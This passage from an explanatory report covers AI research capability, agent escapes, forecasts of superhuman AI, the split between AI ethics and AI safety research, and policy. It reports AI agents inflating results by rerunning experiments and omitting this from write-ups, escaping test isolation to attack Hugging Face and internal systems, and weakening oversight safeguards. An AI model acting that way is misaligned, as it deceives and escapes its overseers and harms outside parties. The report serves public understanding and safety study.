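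Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous assessment, but it made training much slower. After Owen and Bye adjusted for the slowdown, the figure fell to 15%, and even this gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. The human method was probably in newer models' training data, so they had less to invent, but they could not match it either. This suggests that the models have trouble both finding research ideas and carrying them out.

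One invention is a small sample, and few human researchers could produce a publishable training method on request. But a second test had a similar result. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies. In each, agents worked on the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors graded the answer. The agents completed all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both results.

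Ordinary office work falls in between. Epoch AI also tested models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two models met about 65% of the standards that Epoch applies to its own staff's work. In an earlier attempt by one of Epoch's researchers, AI had failed every task. Meeting two-thirds of the standards doesn't mean doing two-thirds of the job, though, because a chart with the right colours and labels but the wrong data may meet most of the requirements and still be worthless.

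OpenAI's measurements of its own researchers' work show a similar unevenness. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents finish an assignment without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures.

| Research task | Earlier success rate | Latest success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) |
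| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% (March 2026) | 35% (October 2026) |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | not given | 79% (August to October 2026) |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | not given | 25% (August to October 2026) |

The rise in the success rate since March may not be entirely due to better agents. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assign. The rate would rise without any improvement in the agents if researchers learned to give them only suitable jobs, but it would understate the improvement if researchers came to trust them with harder ones. OpenAI also asked its researchers what share of their team's staff they would hypothetically give up to keep the agents, and the median answer was 40%. Daily users can misjudge a tool, but they are harder to fool than customers who have only seen an advertisement.

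These results help to explain how AI could speed up research a great deal without being able to do research. Suppose that coding and monitoring take up 60% of a project, and AI does them six times as fast. They then take 10% of the project's original time, the other work still takes 40%, and the project finishes in half the time. Even if AI did the coding and monitoring instantly, the project would still take 40% of its original time, so it could be at most two and a half times as fast until AI also improved at the other work. Whether AI can take over that work, which is largely judgement, therefore matters for predicting superhuman systems.

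### Overselling

The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype* finds both real technical breakthroughs and widespread "AI washing", in which firms call ordinary software AI or exaggerate AI's role in a product. Hiring tools and hospital risk scores are usually far less capable than the system that solved Navier–Stokes.

OpenAI's claim to have built an "AI research intern" is a less clear case, because its agents do take on much of the work a junior researcher might do. But eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that high-level planning was only a small part of what they did. The agents also needed human help at least once on more than half of the tasks they completed that would take a person four to eight hours. Human interns need help too, so the name is not absurd, but it suggests a steadier and more independent worker than the figures show.

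The models also overstate their own results. In Epoch AI's experiment, both repeated nearly identical training runs until chance made a useless method look better. Their working notes show that they recognised this would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's omitted them. Owen and Bye are unsure whether to call this cheating or confusion. Either way, a person has to check everything such an agent reports, which uses up some of the time the agent saves. AI safety researchers study this kind of misleading conduct, so the same report can lead a customer to complain about an unreliable product and a researcher to worry about deception.

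OpenAI's withdrawal of three mathematics papers seems less serious. The company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 6 October 2026 and withdrew three the next day over a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Three papers are 0.4% of the total, so the withdrawal is weak evidence that the achievement was inflated. But it shows the value of computer-checking, since a proof checker would catch a wrong sign in any argument it verified. According to the Xena Project, about 45% of the manuscripts came with code for such a check.

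### Agents that left their test environments

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is evidence about both the capability and the conduct of AI models. OpenAI says in its technical report that agents got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet, then attacked its own research systems and Hugging Face's. Two models took part, though an unreleased research model was responsible for much of the activity. OpenAI describes the actions as an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the security tests it had set them.

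The agents' behaviour was partly at fault. Nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face, and they succeeded at the test by breaking its limits. Engineers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the designers did not intend. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists misalignment in the company's training and tests among the causes, and also mentions difficult tasks that gave the agents no "safe exit".

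OpenAI was also at fault. It had switched off some safeguards so that the tests would reveal the models' full abilities. Its agents had been communicating with one another in unexpected ways since May, and had caused an outage in early July. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI says that the protections it applies to its public products, which were not in place during the tests, would have detected the attack as unsafe.

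The agents would not have reached Hugging Face if the isolation had held, or if they had respected the limits of the test. The weak isolation and the agents' behaviour were therefore both causes of the harm.

OpenAI shut down a service it used for training and temporarily paused some training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. In October the company disclosed that two of its coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI, which they could do only because they had access to those safeguards. California's attorney general now alleges at least 80 escapes from OpenAI's test environments. A first escape might be bad luck, but the company is more at fault for each later one because it knows what its agents tend to do.

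Anthropic has also disclosed that its agents got out of a test environment and hacked other systems, as Reuters noted in December. An agent can get out only if the isolation fails, so the company is responsible for at least part of what follows. How much to blame the agent's behaviour depends on what it had reason to believe. If an agent mistakes a real computer for part of an exercise, it is doing what its developers asked, but in the wrong place, and they can fix the problem by designing the exercise better. An agent that recognises the computer is real and attacks it anyway has a more dangerous fault, because it would need watching even in a well-designed exercise.

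These disclosures seem unlikely to be advertising. A company that admits its models can hack does show buyers how powerful they are, but OpenAI also admitted to attacking another firm's systems and overlooking its own alarms, and it now faces a lawsuit.

### Whether superhuman systems are coming

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions about AI progress with what happened. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world affairs, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were somewhat too optimistic. Events they predicted for six months ahead tended to happen in six to 18 months. By that measure, executives do exaggerate, but their critics underestimate progress by a larger margin.

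Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* is more favourable to the forecasters. In the survey it examined, the median predictions for the end of 2025 were mostly close, and only the cybersecurity prediction was far too low.

| Prediction | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, at the end of 2025 | Median in the survey Epoch AI examined | 40% | 40.7% |
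| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | Todd, August 2025 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| When AI would solve an open problem of Millennium Prize standard | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| Task length at 80% reliability at the end of 2026 | Most forecasters on a panel | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

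Todd has argued since March 2025 that AI might match people at most work by 2030, so he has a reason to choose predictions in which sceptics underestimated AI. But he reports his own mistakes, such as giving AI only a 7% chance of solving a problem of that standard by the end of 2027. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted that AI would make such progress in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus called this "pure fantasy".

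Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on national income or employment by now. AI progress surprised them most in mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers. Forecasters who underestimated AI there might still be right about work that depends on judgement. The Remote Labor Index weakens this defence, because scores rose quickly even though much freelance work has no answer that a computer can check.

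The case that superhuman systems are close depends largely on AI speeding up its own development. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because of AI. The uncertainty range is roughly 1.3 to three times as fast, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The gains could compound if better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

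Outsiders cannot fully check the starting point of that extrapolation. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, and much of it had several plausible interpretations. Cotra's extrapolation is also "naive" in that it assumes nothing slows the process. METR found no bottleneck so far, but the tests in which models failed to invent a training method or design a useful evaluation suggest where one might be.

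The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026 as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that a self-reinforcing cycle of AI research will produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for the automation of all work was 2040. This forecast is sceptical by the standards of the field, but it is far from a prediction that superhuman systems will never arrive, and a 20% chance in just over two years is higher than the risks most people insure their houses against.

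The claim that such systems will never arrive could still be true, since progress may stall at the kind of judgement that models currently lack. But it is now a forecast about the limits of a fast-improving technology, and its supporters can no longer prove it by pointing to the failures of today's products. The date matters to governments because they need time to prepare. A government that needs five years to hire and train a team of inspectors could have them at work well before Erdil's median date, but not before Cotra's.

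## How separate are the two research communities?

A government that wants to inspect advanced AI will probably hire many of its inspectors from AI ethics and AI safety. If people in the two communities rarely meet, a team from one may not know what the other would look for. Roytburg and Miller tried to measure how separate the communities are by looking at who writes papers with whom, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh by looking at whether papers in one field discuss the other. Both studies found little contact, but the amount depends heavily on how they sorted the papers.

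### Who writes with whom

For a study released in December 2025, Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences on machine learning, language technology, and AI safety or ethics, covering 2020 to 2025. They drew up 114 keywords for safety, such as "reward hacking" and "loss of control", and 102 for ethics, such as "algorithmic bias" and "worker surveillance". In a trial on 225 hand-labelled papers, the safety keywords matched 41% of the papers they should have excluded, and the ethics keywords matched 56%. The researchers therefore used a language model to screen the title and abstract of every matching paper and remove those mainly about something else, which left 6,442. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions, and each agreed with more than 90% of them.

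Roytburg and Miller classified a paper as safety if it matched only safety keywords, ethics if it matched only ethics keywords, and mixed if it matched both. They classified authors the same way, using all of each author's papers. They then drew a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, linking any two who had written a paper together.

They measured homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves, as the share of links that join two members of the same community. Suppose a network has ten links, of which five join two safety researchers, three join two ethics researchers, and two join one of each. Eight of the ten links are within a community, so homophily is 80%. Seven links involve a safety researcher, and five of those, or 71%, are within safety. Five links involve an ethics researcher, and three of those, or 60%, are within ethics. The overall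 figure is higher than either group's because each link between the communities is counted in both groups' figures but only once in the total.

In the actual co-authorship network, homophily (the share of links that stay within one community) was 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. If the same researchers had chosen co-authors without regard to field, about half of the links would have stayed within one community. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors, homophily rose to 90.7%, so people with many co-authors account for a large share of the links between the two communities.

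### How far the result depends on the sorting

Another of their results seems to contradict this picture. About half of the authors in the network had matched keywords from both fields.

| | Safety only | Ethics only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 44.6% | 45.9% | 9.5% |
| Authors with at least two papers | 27.0% | 22.0% | 51.0% |

Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaborations between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics", but that can't be right. If someone who has written only safety papers writes one with someone who has written only ethics papers, the joint paper counts towards both authors' records, so at least one of them becomes mixed. Every link between the two communities must therefore involve an author whom the table calls mixed. The three homophily figures are also exactly consistent with each other if there are only two groups, with no third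 group for mixed authors. Presumably Roytburg and Miller assigned each mixed author to whichever side supplied more of that author's keywords.

If so, a link between two people who each do 60% of their work on safety and 40% on ethics counts as staying within safety. The 83.1% could therefore include many links between people who work on both, and it probably makes the communities look more separate than they are.

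The 51% figure is probably off in the other direction, because an author needs only one stray keyword to count as mixed. The safety list includes ordinary words such as "testing" and "validation", so a paper about testing a hiring tool for gender bias could match both lists. It also includes "explainability", which AI ethics researchers study too, so a paper on how to explain a refused loan might count as pure safety if it used none of the ethics keywords. Better keywords would only partly solve the problem, since Harding and Kirk-Giannini show that researchers do not agree on what AI safety is.

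Roytburg and Miller's claim that contact between the fields is fragile has weaker support. In their abstract, they attribute more than 85% of bridging connections to 5% of papers, but the underlying figures count authors, not papers. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers and found that the best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of them. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the same 5% still lay on 86.4%. A few prolific people hold most co-authorship networks together, so the figure is weak evidence about this particular divide.

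They also counted how many pairs of authors could be connected by a chain of at most five links. This was possible for 16.9% of pairs with one author from each field, compared with 21.5% when the field labels were assigned at random, which is evidence of separation. However, it was possible for only 15.0% of pairs within AI ethics, against 23.6% within AI safety. An ethics researcher is therefore slightly easier to reach from AI safety than from elsewhere in AI ethics, which suggests that AI ethics researchers are only loosely connected to one another.

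The study leaves out preprints, where much AI safety work appears. Only about a fifth of its papers came from FAccT and AIES, the two main AI ethics conferences, and most of the rest came from general conferences on machine learning and language. The study may therefore miss the people in each community who have the least contact with the other.

### Four ways of treating the other field

Two researchers can know each other's work well without writing together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh published their study in March 2026, and the latest version covers 3,555 papers. A language model scored each paper from one to four on how directly it engages with the other field's positions, and again from one to four on how far it brings the two fields' concerns together. The combination of scores places the paper in one of four modes.

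| Mode | What it means | Papers | From AI ethics | From AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | Trying mainly to discredit the other side | 32 | 26 | 6 |
| Disengagement | Refusing or avoiding any serious discussion of the other side | 3,392 | about half | about half |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Acknowledging the other side while each pursues its own agenda | 72 | 24 | 48 |
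| Critical bridging | Setting out disagreements openly while looking for common ground and joint work | 59 | 21 | 38 |

Disengaged papers make up 95.4% of the total. Confrontational papers are rare in both fields but more common in AI ethics (1.48%) than in AI safety (0.34%). That fits Häggström's impression that most calls for the other camp to step back come from AI ethics. AI ethics researchers could reply that the community with less money has more to complain about. Papers are also poor evidence about the quarrel, because people mostly conducted it in open letters, interviews and blog posts, such as Bender's essay on the "schism".

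The word "disengagement" makes the main result sound worse than it is. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but the model was instructed to give the lowest engagement score to any paper that never addressed the other field, even if it shared a topic with that field. A paper on image recognition in fog has no reason to discuss labour rights. The 95.4% therefore includes people who avoid the other field, people who have never heard of it and people whose subject has nothing to do with it.

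To check the model, the researchers had people judge 272 of the papers independently. The final agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.68 for engagement and 0.62 for bringing concerns together. This is fairly good, and easily enough to show that most papers ignore the other field. The counts for the rare modes are less reliable, because a small error rate could change them a lot. If the model had wrongly called 1% of the disengaged papers confrontational, that would be 34 papers, more than the whole confrontational group.

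Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also had a model record the positions that the 163 papers outside the disengagement category took on particular risks and remedies. Of 1,254 positions, 71% supported the idea, 26% supported it with reservations, and only 1.4% rejected it. Nobody checked these labels independently, but they suggest that even papers critical of the other field mostly argue for something.

### Shared problems and separate ones

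One of the two researchers also sorted papers from both fields by the risks and remedies they address, based on titles and abstracts. They highlight seven problems that both communities study, usually to answer different questions.

| Problem | Emphasis in AI ethics | Emphasis in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions nobody can explain | Explanations that the people affected can use | Understanding and controlling a model's inner workings |
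| Wrong assumptions about what a system should or can do | Misunderstandings between people and AI, and biases that emerge in use | Badly specified requirements and abilities |
| Unreliable benchmarks | Fair outcomes | Poor performance, misuse and uncontrollable abilities |
| Weak governance | Liability and accountability | Technical reliability throughout a system's life |
| Secrecy about training data | Accountability, copyright and abusive material | What models memorise and how well they generalise |
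| Conditions that change after training | Whether a fair system stays fair | Whether a working system keeps working |
| Malicious use | Unethical commands and, more recently, bypassed safeguards | Bypassed safeguards and poisoned training data |

Other problems belong almost entirely to one field. AI ethics researchers study environmental inequity, algorithms that manage workers, data collected without consent, and automated decisions that people cannot challenge. AI safety researchers study systems that tamper with their own rewards, take dangerous actions while learning, improve themselves, collude with one another, or give a false account of their reasoning.

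The wording of the two literatures is becoming more similar, mostly because AI safety papers are moving towards the language of AI ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that this may only be because AI writing tools are making all scientific prose sound alike.

They propose five openings for joint work. The largest is an account of what tests of AI can prove, since about three-quarters of the 163 papers, in both fields alike, deal with that question. Researchers in the two fields have raised much the same problem with these tests. AI ethics researchers complain that many benchmarks never define what they measure. In AI safety, Levinstein and Herrmann found that a tool meant to detect whether a model considers a sentence true might instead be detecting whether the sentence contains a negation.

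Researchers could also study how safeguards interfere with one another and who gets hurt as a result. Weidinger and colleagues noted in 2021 that methods for reducing toxic language had made models biased against marginalised groups. Ghazi and colleagues proved that making a system both robust and private is harder than achieving either alone.

Open-weight models need technical work that addresses both fields' concerns. AI safety researchers mostly worry about who might misuse a published model, while AI ethics researchers worry about who controls an unpublished one and who can afford to use it.

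The rarest subject is the safety of many AI systems together, which only six of the 163 papers discuss. Systems that are individually safe might still collude, or all fail at once because they share a faulty component.

The last opening is public oversight of companies that are racing one another. Thirteen of the 38 bridging papers from AI safety deal with the knowledge and authority that overseers need, but only one of the 21 from AI ethics does. This is surprising, because AI ethics researchers have long worked on audits.

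Papers that engage with the other community's research mostly discuss values and governance and rarely contribute technical methods. For example, they often cite discrimination as a harm but seem less likely than papers that don't engage to offer a way to measure or reduce it, though that difference could be due to chance. The work on conflicting safeguards and open-weight models would have to be largely new.

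### Why people stay in their own field

Counting papers cannot show why the two communities stay apart. In August 2026, Bo and colleagues reported a survey of 93 experts in AI safety and ethics and interviews with 17 of them. They asked about human research, which is any study that collects data directly from people, such as an interview or an experiment on how users respond to a chatbot.

Experts in every discipline valued human studies more than they conducted them. The biggest obstacles were lack of time and money. One interviewee said a typical computational paper costs under $1,000, while another had to abandon a $300,000 study of people working with AI after losing a grant. Some junior researchers said their supervisors discouraged human studies. Others doubted that the existing studies measured what they claimed to, a fair objection to some of them.

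Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less than sociotechnical and governance researchers did, and they saw less advantage in human methods than sociotechnical researchers did. But not all technical researchers work on AI safety, since some design fairness measures. The divide may therefore be partly between engineers and social scientists, in which case agreement about extinction risk would not end it.

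Of the 93 experts in the study by Bo and colleagues, 77 identified with more than one research area. This probably overstates how mixed the communities are, because the study recruited mainly through the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which exists to bring the communities together. Even at this conference, one interviewee felt that AI safety dominated because "the safety groups have money and presence". Another thought the attempts to connect the groups "didn't quite work this year".

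AI safety also has its own way of recruiting people. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues imagine a computer science student who wants to use their skills ethically. The student joins a campus group that reads *Superintelligence*, finds online forums about the future of AI and how to do the most good, and decides on a career in reducing AI risk. They then join a company that builds language models and read safety research on the same forums in their spare time. The student can do all of this without meeting anyone from AI ethics.

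Ahmed and colleagues call the AI safety field an epistemic community, meaning a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. Its recruiting and its research reinforce each other. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, helped it grow by paying for many of its organisations and projects. The fund closed after FTX went bankrupt, but the community kept growing, and its members now work throughout industry, universities and policy organisations. This account helps explain why so many co-authors come from the same community. It doesn't show that AI safety is unusually closed, because, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out, hardly anyone has studied AI ethics in the same way.

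### Does separation mean they should work together?

Roytburg and Miller conclude that the fields need to integrate, and recommend shared benchmarks, conference tracks with mixed review panels, and research that combines both fields' methods. Their network figures cannot support such a broad conclusion, because specialisation also keeps people apart. Tax lawyers seldom write with criminal lawyers, for example, and this isn't considered a problem for the law. Showing that AI safety and AI ethics are unusually separate would require comparing them with other pairs of neighbouring fields, such as computer vision and language technology, which neither study does.

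Separate fields also have an advantage because they can catch different errors. Suppose two teams inspect the same AI product, and each misses 20% of its dangerous faults. If their mistakes are unrelated, both teams miss only 4% of the faults. If they have learned the same methods and overlook the same things, together they still miss 20%. A shared benchmark could lead both fields to overlook the same faults, and it would also give companies a single test to train their models for. Roytburg and Miller give the example of a benchmark that requires a model to resist attempts to bypass its safeguards while also treating different groups fairly. It would be useful for exposing conflicts between the two aims, but it should not replace each field's own tests.

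AI safety and AI ethics researchers can correct each other's mistakes only when they study the same problem, and much of the time they don't. Their independence is therefore most valuable for the seven problems they share.

Outside critics are more useful to a field when its members have similar backgrounds. If a thousand AI safety researchers learned what to worry about from the same forums, they are likely to share some blind spots, and their agreement is weaker evidence than that of a thousand people who reached the same view separately. The same is true of AI ethics researchers who learned from the same few supervisors and conferences.

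Separation is most clearly harmful when one group's solution causes the other group's problem. An engineer who measures only how much toxic language a filter removes will not notice that it also makes the model treat some groups of people worse. According to Bo and colleagues, developers of explainable AI assumed that people would work better with AI if they could see reasons for its decisions, but studies of actual users later found that explanations can make people rely on the AI too much. In both cases, the engineers needed someone who would ask a different question. When problems are not connected in this way, as with a robot's dangerous experiments and the collection of personal data without consent, a joint project would take time and teach neither group much.

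Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who argue only for bridging problems, concede that they may underestimate the value of confrontation or separation where a compromise would weaken the rules for AI. An interviewee in Bo and colleagues' study similarly warned against expecting fields to "flatten their differences completely".

Roytburg and Miller suggest joint conference tracks, workshops and doctoral meetings that require technical and social scientists to write together. This would create more links between the two communities, but authors could satisfy the rule by just adding someone's name to a paper. Bo and colleagues have a similar worry about "human-washing", their term for including human participants in research for show.

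People who already know each other's work can cooperate more easily. Bristow and colleagues note that the two communities have often barely interacted, which leads them to talk past one another and makes hostility more likely. Mixed review panels would give them regular contact without a joint project. A fairness researcher reviewing the paper on the toxic-language filter could ask how the filter affects different groups before anyone put it into a product, and neither the reviewer nor the engineer would have to change fields.

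## Which policies serve both concerns, and where do they conflict?

Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety can mostly work on separate problems without interfering with each other. Lawmakers have less freedom, because a rule written for one concern can affect the other. For example, a ban on publishing dangerous models would also keep universities from studying them. The table compares six measures that the two communities often discuss.

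| Measure | Effect on human-conduct concerns | Effect on superhuman-capability concerns | Main source of conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Expose bias and false claims | Look for deception, hacking ability and weak isolation | Who the auditors are and what they test first |
| Incident reporting | Shows which products hurt people | Lets developers learn from small failures | What counts as an incident |
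| Company liability | Compensates victims and rewards care | Rewards care, but cannot make up for a catastrophe | Whether meeting official standards protects a company from lawsuits |
| Limits on open-weight models | Curb some abuse, but leave fewer companies in control | Keep dangerous models from spreading beyond recall | Openness against containment |
| Licences for the largest training runs | Do little about weak products and may protect big firms | Let a government refuse a run before it starts | Cost of entry |
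| A pause | Leaves existing products in use | Gives researchers time | Lost benefits, and rivals who do not pause |

### Audits, incident reports and liability

People concerned about misuse and people concerned about superhuman AI both distrust what companies report about their own products. The first group wants auditors to look for bias, and the second wants them to look for hidden aims. Auditors need the legal right to enter a company, examine its models and publish the results in either case, so a legislature can grant that right for both purposes in a single law.

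It is harder to agree on who the auditors should be. Dario Amodei wants evaluators from organisations such as METR to work inside AI companies, and compares them to the supervisors regulators place in banks. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replies that bank supervisors are there only because the government requires it. He also argues that if evaluators are paid as much as Anthropic's engineers, the money will come from people who have invested in Anthropic, but if they are paid a fifth as much, they will eventually apply for jobs there.

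A government could instead pay inspectors from a tax on all AI companies. Some inspectors would still leave for better-paid jobs in the industry, but no company could fire them for an unwelcome report.

The two concerns conflict over which incidents companies should have to report. Under the European Union's AI Act, a "serious incident" can be a death, serious damage to property or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, so a company might have to report a hiring tool that illegally rejected women. California's 2025 law on advanced models covers events such as a loss of control that injures somebody, and would not cover the hiring tool. A legislature can widen the definition fairly easily, but doing so creates more reports to review.

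Reporting can also conflict with liability, because a company that reports a near miss may give evidence to people who want to sue it. American aviation regulators offer some protection from penalties to pilots who report their own mistakes. AI companies might report more if they had similar protection, but people who want to hold them to account would probably object.

Liability is best suited to concerns about human conduct, since a faulty product usually leaves victims who can sue. It can't compensate anyone for human extinction, but it can make companies pay for the smaller failures that come first. If Hugging Face could recover its full losses from OpenAI's break-in, other laboratories would have a reason to isolate their tests better. Some of this needs no new law. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the agency could do much more to hold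 the industry liable for harm. Both sides would lose if Congress let companies defend themselves in court by showing they had met a weak federal standard.

### Open-weight models, licences and pauses

Once a company publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them, and users can remove the safeguards. People who fear superhuman AI therefore have a strong reason to keep the most capable models private. But everyone would then depend on the few companies that own those models. A hospital could no longer run a strong model on its own computers and would have to send patient records to one of these companies. Outside researchers would see only what the companies chose to show them.

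People who worry about human conduct disagree about whether developers should publish their models, because abusers use published image models to make sexual deepfakes. A rule could restrict publication only for models above some threshold of danger, but a rule in one country would not stop developers elsewhere from publishing.

A licensing scheme would require a company to get permission before a very large training run. This check would come earlier than a test before release, which would have been too late to prevent the Hugging Face break-in. But licensing would do nothing about courtroom risk scores, which take hardly any computing power to build. It could also concentrate power, because a large company can afford the lawyers and safety tests an application requires, while a new competitor may not be able to.

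Any rule based on a model's size raises a similar problem. In October 2026 the White House adviser David Sacks attacked a bill that he said Anthropic had written. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the bill would treat a model as frontier, or leading-edge, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOPs (floating-point operations, or basic calculations). Sacks thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

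A fixed threshold catches more companies as computing gets cheaper. If the cost halved every two years, a training run that cost $50 million in 2026 would cost about $6 million in 2032. But lawmakers can raise the threshold or exempt smaller companies. California's law, for example, reserves its strictest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

A pause that applies only to models stronger than the best existing one, as the 2023 pause letter proposed, would give weaker competitors time to catch up, so it need not favour the leading companies. But it would not stop courts from using biased software or employers from using biased hiring tools.

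Companies that agree to slow down may also break competition law, which is meant to protect customers from such agreements. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes an antitrust suit filed that September over the companies' calls for a slowdown. The suit alleges that coordination could harm paying subscribers. A government-ordered slowdown would avoid this problem. Congress could also allow companies to coordinate on safety. According to Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, members had already written the antitrust bill the laboratories wanted, but House leaders scheduled a vote on AI companies' electricity costs instead.

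### Two tracks in one European law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, addresses both concerns. One set of its rules covers what people use AI for. The Act bans some uses outright, including scoring people's social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet for recognition databases, and, with narrow exceptions, inferring emotions at work or school. It classes other uses as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring and many decisions by police and courts. Sellers of high-risk systems must check their training data for bias, keep records and make human oversight possible.

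The other track regulates general-purpose models by their capability, whatever customers use them for. The Act presumes that a model has "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOPs, the same figure as in the bill Sacks attacked. The developer of such a model must test it, including with deliberate attacks, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Act's introductory text lists both self-copying models and harmful bias as possible systemic risks, so even this track covers more than AI safety.

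Suppose a company sells a hiring tool built on a very large model. The model's developer has to look for dangerous abilities, and the seller has to look for bias in hiring decisions. National authorities mostly supervise the tool, while the European Commission supervises the model. A single law can keep the two jobs separate and still require the developer to give the seller the information it needs.

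The Act lets most sellers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance and developers of the largest models do much of their own testing, so it does not guarantee an independent audit of either the systems or the models. It also exempts much research and testing done before a product reaches the market. A company whose agents escaped from a test could argue that the test was exempt, though the exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions.

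A law that covers both concerns may not treat them equally. Duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. That November, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. Companies had complained that the technical standards they needed were not ready. That reason had nothing to do with extinction, but the delay affected the rules that AI ethics researchers care about most.

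### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

In the United States, where Congress has passed no comparable law, people with different concerns have tried to agree on demands. The broadest attempt is *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which has 33 clauses under five headings. Its supporters wrote it at several workshops, met in New Orleans in January to ratify it, and published it on 4 March.

| Heading | Clauses |
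|---|---|
| Keeping humans in charge | Human control of AI; authority to understand and override it; no superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support; an off-switch; no systems that copy or improve themselves, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction; outside review before anyone develops highly autonomous systems; honesty about capabilities |
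| Avoiding concentration of power | No monopolies; shared prosperity; no exemptions or bailouts for AI companies; products that solve real problems; democratic support for major changes to work and society; no irreversible loss of human choices |
| Protecting the human experience | Protection of family and community bonds; no exploitation of children; no stunting of their growth; safety tests for chatbots before release; labels on AI-generated content; no AI that poses as a human or a professional; no addictive design |
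| Human agency and liberty | No legal personhood for AI; trustworthiness; freedom of speech, religion and association; rights over personal data; no exploitation of data on mental states; no systems that enfeeble their users |
| Responsibility of companies | No use of AI as a shield against liability; liability for defects and false claims; criminal penalties for some executives; independent safety standards; no undue influence over the rules; a way to find out why harm occurred and who is responsible; professional duties for AI in fields such as medicine and law |

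According to the Declaration, 908 individuals and 313 organisations have signed it. Hardin (2026), in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, lists the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the consumer group Public Citizen as supporters. Individual endorsers include Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon and Meredith Whittaker, who had criticised talk of extinction for sidelining people AI already harms. Hardin does not name DAIR or the AI Now Institute as supporters.

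People who fear superhuman AI got a conditional ban on superintelligence. In return, they backed rules on addictive chatbots and data privacy that would do little to prevent a takeover. People who worry about human conduct got strong clauses on liability and children, but none of the 33 clauses mentions copyright, the environment, or discrimination, the problem around which AI ethics formed. Conservatives who generally distrust regulation accepted a lot of it.

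The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the largest American union federation, published a supplementary statement to fill some of these gaps. It called for stronger bargaining rights, copyright protection and safeguards for workers' civil rights. It also stressed AI's limitations and denied that adopting it is inevitable, whereas the Declaration's preamble warns of a race to replace people in most jobs. The signatories can evidently support the same clauses without agreeing on how capable AI will be, which Stix and Maas call an incompletely theorised agreement.

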